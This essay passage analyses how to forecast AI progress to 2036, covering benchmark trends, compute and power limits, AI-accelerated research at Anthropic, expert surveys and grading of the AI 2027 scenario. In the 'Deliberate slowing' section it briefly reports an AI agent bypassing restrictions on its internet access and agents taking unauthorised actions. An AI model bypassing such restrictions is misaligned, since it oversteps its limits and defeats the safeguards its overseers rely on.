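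Nobody could have predicted the date of this jump from the March score of 0.5%. Scores on a sigmoid are easiest to extrapolate as log-odds, and 0.5% corresponds to log-odds of −5.3. If the log-odds had risen by 2 a year, the best model would have reached 50% in late 2028. They actually rose at a rate of about 13 a year, which would bring the score to 50% in August 2026. A single score can't show the slope, and a score near zero is also a poor guide to the starting point, because a few lucky successes can double it. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because most models score near zero on them.

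By July the forecast was much easier. Extending a straight line in log-odds through the March and July scores gives roughly 65% for early September, very close to GPT-6 Astra's standard result. Two points are far too few to trust the line, so the match is partly luck. Still, the match fits Erdil's view that extrapolation works fairly well for tasks AI can already do to some minimal standard, and badly for tasks it can't do at all.

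The capability index would not have helped in March either. In Epoch AI's table, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 155.0 and Claude Opus 5 scores 161.6. This 6.6-point gain is almost exactly what would be expected over five and a half months at 14 points a year. Ordinary progress on the index therefore coincided with a rise from 0.5% to 30% on one benchmark. Developers may also have started to train models for this kind of puzzle once the benchmark was public, which nobody could have inferred from earlier scores.

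Specific failures are therefore a weak basis for a ten-year forecast. Someone who listed the tasks AI could not do in March 2026, and predicted that it would still be unable to do them in 2036, would have been wrong about ARC-AGI-3 within six months. But ARC-AGI-3 may not be typical, because people notice a benchmark much more when its scores jump than when they stay near zero.

### AI on real tasks inside AI companies

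OpenAI and Google have both published data on how often AI succeeds at tasks of different lengths in their own work. In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), the writer Ramez Naam used these data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do. At Google, AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes. At OpenAI, the task length for the same success rate was about 16 minutes, after Naam adjusted it upwards to account for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools.

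Naam compared these figures with estimates based on benchmarks, using a rule of thumb that the 80% time horizon doubles with every five points on the ECI. The estimates were about six hours for Google, 41 times its figure, and about nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times its figure. The forecast in the original AI 2027 scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100.

Part of the gap comes from the way people measure task length. METR says its time horizon is closer to the time needed by someone with little background knowledge, such as a new employee or an outside contractor. Naam reports an estimate that an expert in a field could be up to ten times faster than the general programmers whose work METR times. If the full factor of ten applied, a task that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes would take a contractor nearly three hours, and the benchmark estimates would be only three or four times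 too long.

The 80% standard may also make the figures look small to a reader used to METR's usual chart, which uses a 50% standard. If success falls with task length as in the earlier example, where $\beta$ was 0.4, the 50% time horizon is about 11 times the 80% one. Sixteen minutes at 80% would then correspond to about three hours at 50%. This roughly agrees with the 46% success rate OpenAI reported for research tasks of two to four hours.

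These adjustments don't remove the gap. Naam points out that benchmark designers favour tasks a program can mark as right or wrong, which leaves out much of the messiness of ordinary work, even in computer science. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists the difference between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. It describes some odd attempts to measure this difference, including simulated vending machines and a real café where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

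### More code, but fewer extra releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised software developers' coding activity by as much as 180% but their software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads didn't rise correspondingly.

These numbers are compatible with a large, real gain in coding. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the work behind a release. If that part becomes 2.8 times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the same team can make 30% more releases. The other 64% limits the gain, as in the models of weak links.

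The calculation does not show what makes up the other 64%. AI may be unable to decide which features users want or judge whether a program is safe to ship. Or it may be able to do both, but some companies still require a manager to approve every release. Some of the extra activity may also be code that nobody needed, because developers who can produce a new version in minutes have less reason to think about it first. Downloads also depend on how much software people want, which faster programming does not change.

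### Why results at work fall short of test results

Slow organisations could plausibly explain the small rise in releases, but not the low success rates at OpenAI and Google. Those rates measure whether AI completed a task, regardless of what the company did with the result. Both companies also have early access to the best models and strong reasons to use them well. The remaining explanations are a difference in measurement, which could account for most of the gap, and weakness in some capabilities that benchmarks do not test.

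Researchers could separate these two with a fairly simple experiment, asking outside programmers to attempt a sample of OpenAI's internal tasks under METR's conditions. If the outsiders took ten times as long as OpenAI's staff, most of the gap would come from the units. Researchers could then give AI agents written notes on the background knowledge that the staff have. A sharp rise in the agents' success rate would suggest that they had lacked information more than ability. If the rate hardly changed, the agents would more likely be missing capabilities such as judgement or noticing their own mistakes.

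For a forecast of 2036, whether the gap is growing matters much more than its size today. At 14 ECI points a year, Naam's rule of thumb implies that the time horizon on tests doubles about every 4.3 months. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if the time horizon for real work doubled just as often, it would stay less than two years behind. If it doubled only half as often, the gap would grow to about 500,000-fold in ten years.

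Naam argues that AI performance on real work is improving much more slowly. He reports that OpenAI's 80% time horizon for internal tasks grew far less between June and October 2026 than either the METR trend or the AI 2027 scenario implied. But four months is roughly one doubling at the expected rate, which is too little to establish a different long-term trend. Researchers may also have given the agents harder tasks as the agents improved, which would have held the success rate down. Another two years of OpenAI results on a fixed mix of tasks should show whether the slower growth was real.

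## Forecasts built from the causes of progress

A forecaster who knows why AI improves can ask whether the causes will last. The forecaster lists what companies put into AI (such as chips, money and research), forecasts each input, and works out how capability responds. Some inputs have limits that a trend line doesn't show, and accounting for them is a real advantage in a ten-year forecast. But the inputs also affect one another, and a small mistake about these effects can ruin the forecast.

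### The inputs and how fast they grow

Most of these models combine two quantities. *Training compute*, $T$, is the number of calculations used to train a model. *Algorithmic efficiency*, $A$, measures how little compute a given result needs, so a method that needs a third as much makes $A$ three times as large. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use Epoch AI's data to estimate how the ECI responds to the product of the two:

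$$\text{ECI} = \text{constant} + 6.5\,\ln(A\,T).$$

Each doubling of the product adds about 4.5 points, whether from more chips or better methods. The table gives growth rates collected from other researchers.

| Input | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Training compute of notable models, since 2010 | 4 to 5 times |
| Computing power of all AI chips | 3.3 times |
| Staff at leading AI companies, 2023–2025 | 2 to 3 times |
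| Revenue of AI companies | about 3 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.5 to 10 times |

Revenue may now be growing faster than that. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. Most of the increase comes from Anthropic, which has grown about tenfold a year and makes up a rising share of the total.

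The formula fits the recent past fairly well. If training compute grows 4.5-fold and efficiency triples each year, the ECI should rise by 17 points a year. It has risen by 14 or 15. A closer match would be surprising, since companies have published little about their training compute since 2024.

Training compute has also grown faster than the supply of chips, which can't continue forever. It can continue for a while, because only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and experiments used the rest. OpenAI could in principle make its final runs ten times larger with the same chips, but it would then have no compute left for experiments.

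### Limits on spending and power

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about \$725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% on 2025, according to figures that the *Financial Times* compiled and Tom's Hardware reported. World output is roughly \$120 trillion a year. At 77% a year, the four companies' spending would reach that level after $n$ years, where

$$0.725 \times 1.77^{\,n} = 120, \qquad n = \frac{\ln(120/0.725)}{\ln 1.77} \approx 9.$$

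If world output grows by 5% a year in dollars, the date comes less than a year later. Spending growth therefore has to slow well before 2036. Even if the four companies' spending rose from 0.6% of world output today to 5% by then, it would grow by only about 30% a year on average.

That would still be an extraordinary share for four companies, and someone would have to pay for it. AI companies get much of the money they spend from investors, who expect revenue later. That revenue depends on customers getting more done with AI, and most firms have noticed little effect so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of over 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

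Electricity could become scarce sooner. Epoch AI put the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026 at about 946 megawatts. If the computing power of the largest site grows as fast as the world's supply of AI chips, and the energy needed per calculation falls by 30% a year, the largest site would draw about 4,100 gigawatts after ten years. All the world's power stations now generate roughly 3,500 gigawatts on average. Companies can spread the work over many sites, but they would still need as much electricity in total. Data centres also face local opposition, which stopped at least 20 projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

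### What better algorithms would have to supply

Slower growth in spending would not slow capability growth in proportion, because each dollar buys more computing every year and better algorithms get more out of each calculation. If chip capacity grows 3.3-fold while spending grows 1.77-fold, the remaining factor of about 1.9 comes from cheaper computing. This estimate is rough because the capacity figure covers all the chips in use, while the spending figure covers a single year.

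For the ECI to keep rising by 14 points a year, the product of compute and efficiency has to grow about 8.6-fold a year. The table shows how much of that growth would have to come from efficiency.

| Case | Growth of training compute per year | Efficiency growth needed |
|---|---|---|
| Compute keeps its past pace | 4.5 times | 1.9 times |
| Compute grows only as fast as chips have | 3.3 times | 2.6 times |
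| Spending grows by 30% a year | 2.4 times | 3.6 times |
| Spending grows with world output | 2.0 times | 4.3 times |
| Compute stops growing | 1.0 times | 8.6 times |

Published estimates of efficiency growth cover nearly this whole range. Some are only for *pretraining*, the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that pretraining efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest, while another estimate is threefold. For all stages together, Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate of 3.5-fold and one of tenfold. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, capability could keep its pace without new computing power, but if it grows 2.5-fold, progress would slow soon after growth in computing power did.

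The estimates differ so much because nobody observes efficiency directly. Researchers estimate how much of the improvement in AI came from growth in compute, and attribute the rest to efficiency. Any mistake about compute therefore distorts the efficiency estimate, and the data on compute have been poor since 2024.

It is also doubtful that efficiency would keep growing at its old rate once compute slowed. Gundlach and colleagues found that many improvements help large models more than small ones. An extreme version of this, which Cunningham and colleagues use as an illustration, is

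$$C = \min(A, T)\cdot T,$$

where $C$ is capability on a scale that is not logarithmic. If $T$ stops growing, $C$ can't rise above $T^2$ however clever the algorithms become. Slower growth in compute would also leave researchers with fewer experiments. On the other hand, researchers may have looked mainly for methods that suit large models because large models were on the way. If compute stopped growing, they would have much more reason to look for methods that work without it.

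### When AI helps to do the research

AI could also have the opposite effect by speeding up the search for better algorithms. Better algorithms make better AI, which speeds up the search further. People often call this feedback *recursive self-improvement*, but disagree about how strong it must be to qualify. Cunningham and colleagues instead define *self-sustaining acceleration* as AI progress that keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and chips stays fixed.

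Suppose researchers double algorithmic efficiency, which adds 4.5 points to the ECI. The next doubling will be harder, because they have already found the easier improvements. In recent years research effort and efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, which suggests that research effort has to double for the next doubling to come as quickly as the last. If an AI that is 4.5 points better doubles the effective research effort by itself, progress continues at the same pace without more people or chips, and if it more than doubles it, progress accelerates.

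Let $g_A$ and $g_R$ be the growth rates of efficiency and research effort, and let $s$ be the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the ECI. The condition for a self-sustaining acceleration is

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}\times s \times 6.5 > 1.$$

If the growth rates are equal, $s$ has to exceed about 0.15. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make research at Anthropic about 15% more productive.

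Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% per point. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet alongside its first coding agent in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that its newest model made them four times as productive, which is a gain of 9% per point when compounded over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.

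The fourfold gain is probably too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets it to mean that AI helps as much as making every employee four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking, which it considers very unlikely. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, defends a lower figure. He calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output, based on Anthropic's engineers merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Others at METR disagree with him, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A twofold gain would be only 4% per point.

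But the threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that efficiency triples each year. If we use the tenfold estimate instead, with the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, and a gain of 9% would be enough. The 9% is also an average over 16 points. If most of the gain came with the last few points, the current feedback could already exceed even the 15% threshold. Two of the economists call the calibration in METR (2026) very loose and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

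AI may also speed up some parts of the research and leave others alone. Suppose training a model has two steps that each use half of the compute, and AI agents find a way to do one of them with almost none. The total compute needed falls by about half and then stops falling, because the other step still has to be done. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) guess that pretraining will be the hard part for AI agents, because testing whether a change works at full scale is slow and expensive, while agents can try thousands of prompts cheaply.

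An acceleration could also be confined to work that a computer can check, such as making code run faster. Much of AI research is work of this kind, so that would be enough to keep the feedback going. AI might then improve no faster than before at work that is harder to check, such as much of accounting.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

From mid-August to late October 2026, four METR researchers worked at Anthropic, trying to measure how much its progress had sped up. They interviewed about 15 staff and examined internal data, including scores for unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. The researchers would not be surprised if the true figure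 was 1.3 or 3 times.

The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which its models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, which would mean that AI's help alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. In informal polls, staff with access to the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considers these answers very weak evidence.

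Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not public, and METR says the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The cuts include much of the analysis of what might slow progress. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to verify, but says explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster too.

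The cuts make some conclusions harder to check than others. The public version still contains the benchmark trend, so readers can argue about the doubling. But they mostly have to take METR's word for how much of the doubling AI caused, and for its finding that no serious bottleneck is in sight for the next 12 months. METR is not confident about the bottleneck finding, because its view changed several times as it got more detailed information.

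The doubling is probably an overestimate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. OpenAI has since published its own analysis, which found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a similar measure, according to Mother Jones. If using AI for research were already speeding up progress greatly, OpenAI should be seeing a large effect too, since many of its employees use tens of thousands of dollars' worth of AI a day.

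Critics also question METR's independence. It takes no payment from AI companies, but it can only do this work if they give it access. One co-author received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it.

Others think the danger is greater than the headline number indicates. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that the data from released models alone could be explained as a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend. In a companion review, METR found that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, brought its forecasts forward by years, largely because of METR's findings.

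A doubling would be very important if it is real, but it would not show that the acceleration can sustain itself. If AI doubled research effort this year and then stopped improving as a researcher, progress would be twice as fast for a while and then slow down again as the remaining improvements got harder to find. The feedback condition depends on how much the next model adds to the speed of research, so METR would need to repeat the measurement over several generations of models. A new training method can also speed up progress, as happened with reasoning models, and that kind of gain may not recur.

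### Deliberate slowing

People can also decide to slow AI down. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused one kind of training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August. It paused training of its most capable models again in September, after an agent bypassed restrictions on its internet access.

Pauses of a few weeks hardly affect a ten-year forecast. At 14 points a year, the ECI rises about half a point in two weeks. But if governments or companies halved that pace for three years, the index would end the decade 21 points lower, the equivalent of a year and a half of progress. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down, but President Trump opposed the idea.

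Faster progress makes deliberate slowing more likely, so a forecaster shouldn't treat pauses as random. OpenAI's pause followed incidents in which its agents did things nobody had authorised, and more capable agents can cause worse incidents. None of the equations above include this feedback, which works against the acceleration.

### Small differences over ten years

Uncertainty about the growth of inputs adds up steadily. If training compute grows fivefold a year instead of fourfold, the ECI ends up about 15 points higher after ten years, or roughly one extra year of progress. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year until 2030 and then only doubles each year until 2036, the ECI ends up about 32 points lower than if compute had kept growing 4.5-fold. That is an 80-fold difference in time horizon by the rule of thumb Naam used, in which every five points double the time horizon.

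Uncertainty about feedback is much worse. Suppose the number of researchers and chips stops growing today, while efficiency is tripling each year, and afterwards

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = (\ln 3)\,A^{E}, \qquad A(0) = 1.$$

Here $E$ is the total strength of the feedback. If $E$ is below 1, growth gradually slows. If it is exactly 1, efficiency keeps tripling every year. If it is above 1, growth speeds up.

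| Feedback strength $E$ | Efficiency after one year | Efficiency after ten years | ECI points gained in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 2.5 times | 55 times | 26 |
| 0.95 | 2.9 times | 6,300 times | 57 |
| 1 | 3.0 times | 59,000 times | 71 |
| 1.05 | 3.1 times | 8.4 million times | 104 |
| 1.1 | 3.2 times | infinite after about nine years | no finite value |

The value of 0.56 corresponds to the 9% estimate from Cunningham and colleagues, in the simple case where past improvements affect the size of new ones only through AI's help. The infinite value in the last row can't happen in reality, because something the equation leaves out, such as chips, data or electricity, would run short first.

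The strength would not stay constant for ten years either. It could rise as AI takes over more of the research, or fall as the work runs into steps that AI can't speed up. The table probably makes the problem look easier than it is. After one year, efficiency has grown 2.9-fold in the second row and 3.1-fold in the fourth. Researchers cannot tell those two apart when their estimates of past efficiency growth range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, but after ten years the two rows differ by a factor of about 1,300.

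## Expert surveys, forecasting tournaments and graded scenarios

In May and June 2016, several hundred machine-learning researchers estimated when AI would be able to do 32 tasks, from folding laundry to proving publishable theorems. Some gave the probability that a task would be feasible within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026. The survey is unusually valuable because those forecasts can now be checked, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting.

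*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of researchers who had published at two leading conferences in 2015. Of the 1,634 contacted, 352 responded. Each respondent saw four tasks chosen at random from a set of 32. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could, if it chose to, do it in less than a year.

### Two ways to ask the same question

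About half of the respondents estimated the probability that a task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The others estimated the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. A consistent forecaster would give matching answers to both versions, but the two groups often disagreed. For a computer-written Top 40 song, respondents asked how long it would take to reach an even chance typically said ten years, while those asked for the chance within ten years typically said 27.5%.

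In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the median answers gave 28 of the 32 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible by 2026 when respondents named years, but only 16 when they named probabilities. Adding up the probabilities gives an expected total of about 13 feasible tasks, while the answers in years imply at least 18. Grace and colleagues knew of no good reason to prefer either set of answers, so they averaged the two.

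The wording mattered even more for questions about AI in general. The survey defined *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents who were asked about HLMI gave a combined forecast of an even chance within 45 years. Others first considered particular occupations, such as truck driver and surgeon, and then estimated when machines could do all occupations. Their combined forecast was an even chance within 122 years. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second date should not be later than the first.

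### Ten of the tasks, ten years later

The table covers ten tasks, chosen for their range of subjects and probabilities. The second and third columns come from different respondents, and each figure is the median answer of perhaps one or two dozen people.

| Task | Chance by 2026 | Year of an even chance | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at new Angry Birds levels | 90% | 2020 | Unclear, no well-known win |
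| Win the World Series of Poker | 70% | 2019 | Met |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players from video of the screen | 70% | 2021 | Unclear, AI beat professionals but not from video |
| Transcribe noisy, accented speech as well as a person | 65% | 2026 | Met |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 55% | 2021 | Unclear, robots can fold but may be too slow |
| Write good Python code for simple algorithms | 50% | 2026 | Met |
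| Write a high-grade school history essay | 25% | 2023 | Met |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 5% | 2051 | Met |
| Routinely find and prove theorems fit for top journals | 5% | 2066 | Probably met, but independence is unclear |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 1% | 2046 | Not shown |

In an interim scoring, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey on progress in AI*, Levermore (2023) had already judged that the poker, transcription and Python tasks had been met. He added in a comment on the LessWrong copy of the post that GPT-4 probably met the essay task. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its mathematics model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, compared with the best human score of 90.

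The theorem task is harder to judge. In November 2026, according to Mother Jones, a mathematician at Anthropic claimed to have used Claude to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof originally ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and Anthropic has since cut it to 76,000, according to thezvi's *AI #196*. A proof of the Riemann Hypothesis goes far beyond an ordinary journal paper, but the task also requires AI to choose the theorems and work autonomously, whereas this problem dates from 1859 and a mathematician was involved in the proof.

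The same post calls AI "remarkably bad" at writing. This is only indirect evidence about the bestseller task, because a book can sell well without being well written.

### Were the researchers too optimistic or too pessimistic?

On average, the forecasts were neither too early nor too late at the interim scoring. Levermore judged that AI had done ten of the 32 tasks by February 2023, compared with about nine expected from the answers given in years. The median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21. Stretching all the predicted waits by a factor of 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.27, and shortening them by the same factor would have worsened it to 0.29. However, Levermore was the only judge, and his own 90% interval for the number of completed tasks was 7 to 15.

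The ten-year total also looks fairly accurate. Adding school essays, the Putnam competition and translation at the level of an untrained bilingual to Levermore's ten gives 13, the same as the expected total from the answers given as probabilities. Several more tasks arguably count, including reading text aloud like a voice actor and handling telephone banking. If most of them do, the total is closer to the 18 or more implied by the answers given in years. The researchers were therefore about right or somewhat too cautious, depending on which unclear cases count and which version of the question is scored.

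The researchers were much less accurate about the order in which AI would pass the tasks. Their order had looked reasonable in 2023, when Levermore randomly reassigned the forecasts among the tasks and the Brier score worsened from 0.21 to 0.31, although he tried only one random order. But he noticed that AI had progressed faster than expected in text and programming, and more slowly in games and robotics. Since then AI has passed the Putnam task, which the researchers expected to take 35 years. It is still unclear whether AI has passed the Angry Birds task, which they expected to take four.

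A forecast of 5% for something that happens has a Brier score of 0.90. If the theorem task counts as met, the two mathematics tasks together add about as much to a forecaster's total error as answering 50% to seven questions. The two errors are probably one mistake, though, because both tasks depend on AI's unexpected progress at mathematical reasoning.

A shift in research effort can explain the slow progress in games. Google DeepMind largely moved on to other problems after its AlphaStar system reached the top 0.2% of StarCraft 2 players in 2019. A well-funded laboratory could perhaps have met the StarCraft and Angry Birds tasks years ago, in which case both were feasible as the survey defined the word. Levermore counted only public achievements, so he may have scored some correct forecasts as wrong.

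Getting the total right would have been little help to someone choosing a career in 2016. The respondents gave machines a 30% chance of being able to replace retail salespeople within ten years, against 5% for the theorem task, which made mathematics look much safer than shop work. Proving theorems is only part of a mathematician's job, but many mathematicians would have expected to keep that part.

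The survey's respondents also estimated the chance that machines would be able to do AI researchers' jobs better and more cheaply than humans. The median estimate was 0% within ten years and 1% within twenty. Some forecasters now expect this to happen in 2027.

### Repeated surveys and moving dates

AI Impacts has repeated the survey three times. Its latest results appeared in September 2026, but respondents answered in December 2024, before many of the advances described above. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports the sequence of dates for HLMI. The table adds the dates for automating every occupation.

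| Asked in | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance that machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The forecast date for HLMI moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in the 2022 survey, a larger change than the two-year difference suggests. If HLMI is equally likely to arrive in any year, given that it has not arrived yet, a median wait of 45 years in 2016 would still be 45 years in 2022, and the date would move to 2067. The 2022 forecast was eight years earlier than that. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which surveyed 296 researchers in 2019, those who had also answered in 2016 moved their combined date later, from 2062 to 2076, though the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant.

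If forecasters can predict that their next revision will bring the date forward, they should bring it forward now. Three revisions in the same direction are therefore limited evidence that researchers were reacting too slowly, because a run of unexpected advances could produce the same pattern and the surveys sampled different people.

Sarma and colleagues argue that the shift in forecasts towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all show it. But the people behind them saw the same chatbots and read the same benchmark results, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three groups who had learned about AI separately.

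The people who answer may also differ from those who know most. In the latest survey, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580. It thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because these companies now publish less in the journals and conferences it used to find respondents. The direction of this bias is uncertain. Employees of these companies see unreleased models, but they also chose to work there and benefit from optimism.

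### Shorter tests

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and *superforecasters* (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. Four questions about AI had been settled by the summer of 2025. One was whether AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so that July. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and AI experts 8.6%. The other three were about scores on benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. On average across the four questions, superforecasters had given the actual result a chance of about 10%, and AI experts about 25%.

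Both groups therefore underestimated progress, and the people with the best general forecasting records did worse. Four questions are a small sample, and these were related, so one underestimate of how fast language models would improve could explain every miss.

*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports the tournament's forecasts of when "advanced AI" will arrive. The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120, and the experts' was 2046, with an interval from 2029 to 2097. Superforecasters expected slower progress than the experts on both the short-term and long-term questions, and they did poorly on the short-term ones, which is a reason to give their 2060 date less weight. But only nine of the experts who gave a date specialised in AI.

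It is impractical to wait until 2060 to pay a prize, so for distant questions the tournament used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for predicting what another group of careful forecasters will say. This encourages them to think hard, but also to stay close to the conventional view even if they have good grounds to reject it.

The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. The panel's median expert predicted a top score of 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a benchmark of difficult programming problems, and AI reached 33%. The benchmark's problem sets change, so the forecast and the result may refer to problems of different difficulty. The figures support calling the forecast too low, but not concluding that progress was more than twice as fast as expected.

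Forecasters who expected rapid progress did better in 2025. In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, AI Futures Project, the organisation behind AI 2027, reviews its survey of forecasts for 2025. The combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. The respondents' median date for AI better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030.

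They were volunteers who probably followed AI more closely than most people. Their success in forecasting benchmark scores is some reason to trust them, but a one-year forecast of scores depends mainly on the recent trend. The 2030 date also depends on whether high scores carry over to work that benchmarks don't test.

### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes month by month how AI might automate AI research and become superhuman. Its title led many readers to think that the team expected this to happen in 2027. They later clarified in a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The median can be later than the most likely year because a forecast of this kind usually has a long tail of late dates.

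A detailed scenario is easier to grade than a median date because it describes what the world should look like along the way, though a scenario that combines hundreds of claims is almost certain to be wrong in some respects. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario's predictions for 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo concluded that progress on the measurable predictions had been about 65% as fast as the scenario projected, and a later estimate was nearer 75%.

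In the scenario, AI becomes a superhuman programmer in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would take 35 months and happen in about March 2028. At 75%, it would take 31 months and happen in about November 2027. This calculation assumes the percentage stays constant, although progress in the scenario speeds up as AI takes over more of the research.

Authors who grade their own predictions know what they meant by vague claims, but they also decide which claims to grade, how to weight them and what counts as close enough. Kurzweil gave his predictions grades more than twice as high as the first group of volunteers did. The AI 2027 grades are more believable because they are based partly on public numbers and the authors reported that progress was behind the scenario's schedule. But they had already moved their own dates later by then, so finding slower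 progress agreed with what they believed at the time. Grades from independent people working from a fixed list of claims would be better evidence.

The verdict also depends heavily on the measure. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the AI-driven speed-up at Anthropic was five months ahead of the scenario. Naam instead made a comparison with work inside OpenAI and found that the scenario was far ahead of reality. Both could be right, because the first comparison uses the speed of research, mostly as measured by benchmarks, and the second uses the length of real tasks that AI completes.

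### How the authors changed their dates

The AI 2027 team moved its dates later during 2025 and earlier again in April 2026. In August 2026 Kokotajlo still gave an even chance that a *superhuman AI researcher* would exist before 2029. The team uses this term for AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Lifland's median was around 2030. On 10 November the whole team said that such an AI would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow AI down.

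The main reason was METR's investigation at Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues took its findings to imply that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance, so they concluded that the model had been wrong.

An alternative is that the measurement was wrong. Suppose a forecaster trusts the model and starts at 4%. She thinks an investigation like METR's would report at least 1.7 nine times in ten if that were true, and two times in ten if it were not. After seeing the report, she should give it a probability of

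$$\frac{0.04 \times 0.9}{0.04 \times 0.9 + 0.96 \times 0.2} \approx 16\%.$$

She could treat 1.7 as established only if she distrusted the model or trusted the measurement more. Lifland and colleagues had other evidence too, and there is little reason to hold on to a model less than a year old. But they posted quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and said the modelling might contain errors.

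They ran several other extrapolations. Most gave dates between July and December 2027, and one based on staff estimates of how much AI raised their productivity gave mid-2028. Their own model, restricted to runs that matched the reported speed-up, gave February 2027. These methods are not fully independent, because most of them start from Anthropic's figures or METR's reading of them. If those overstate the speed-up, most of the dates are too early.

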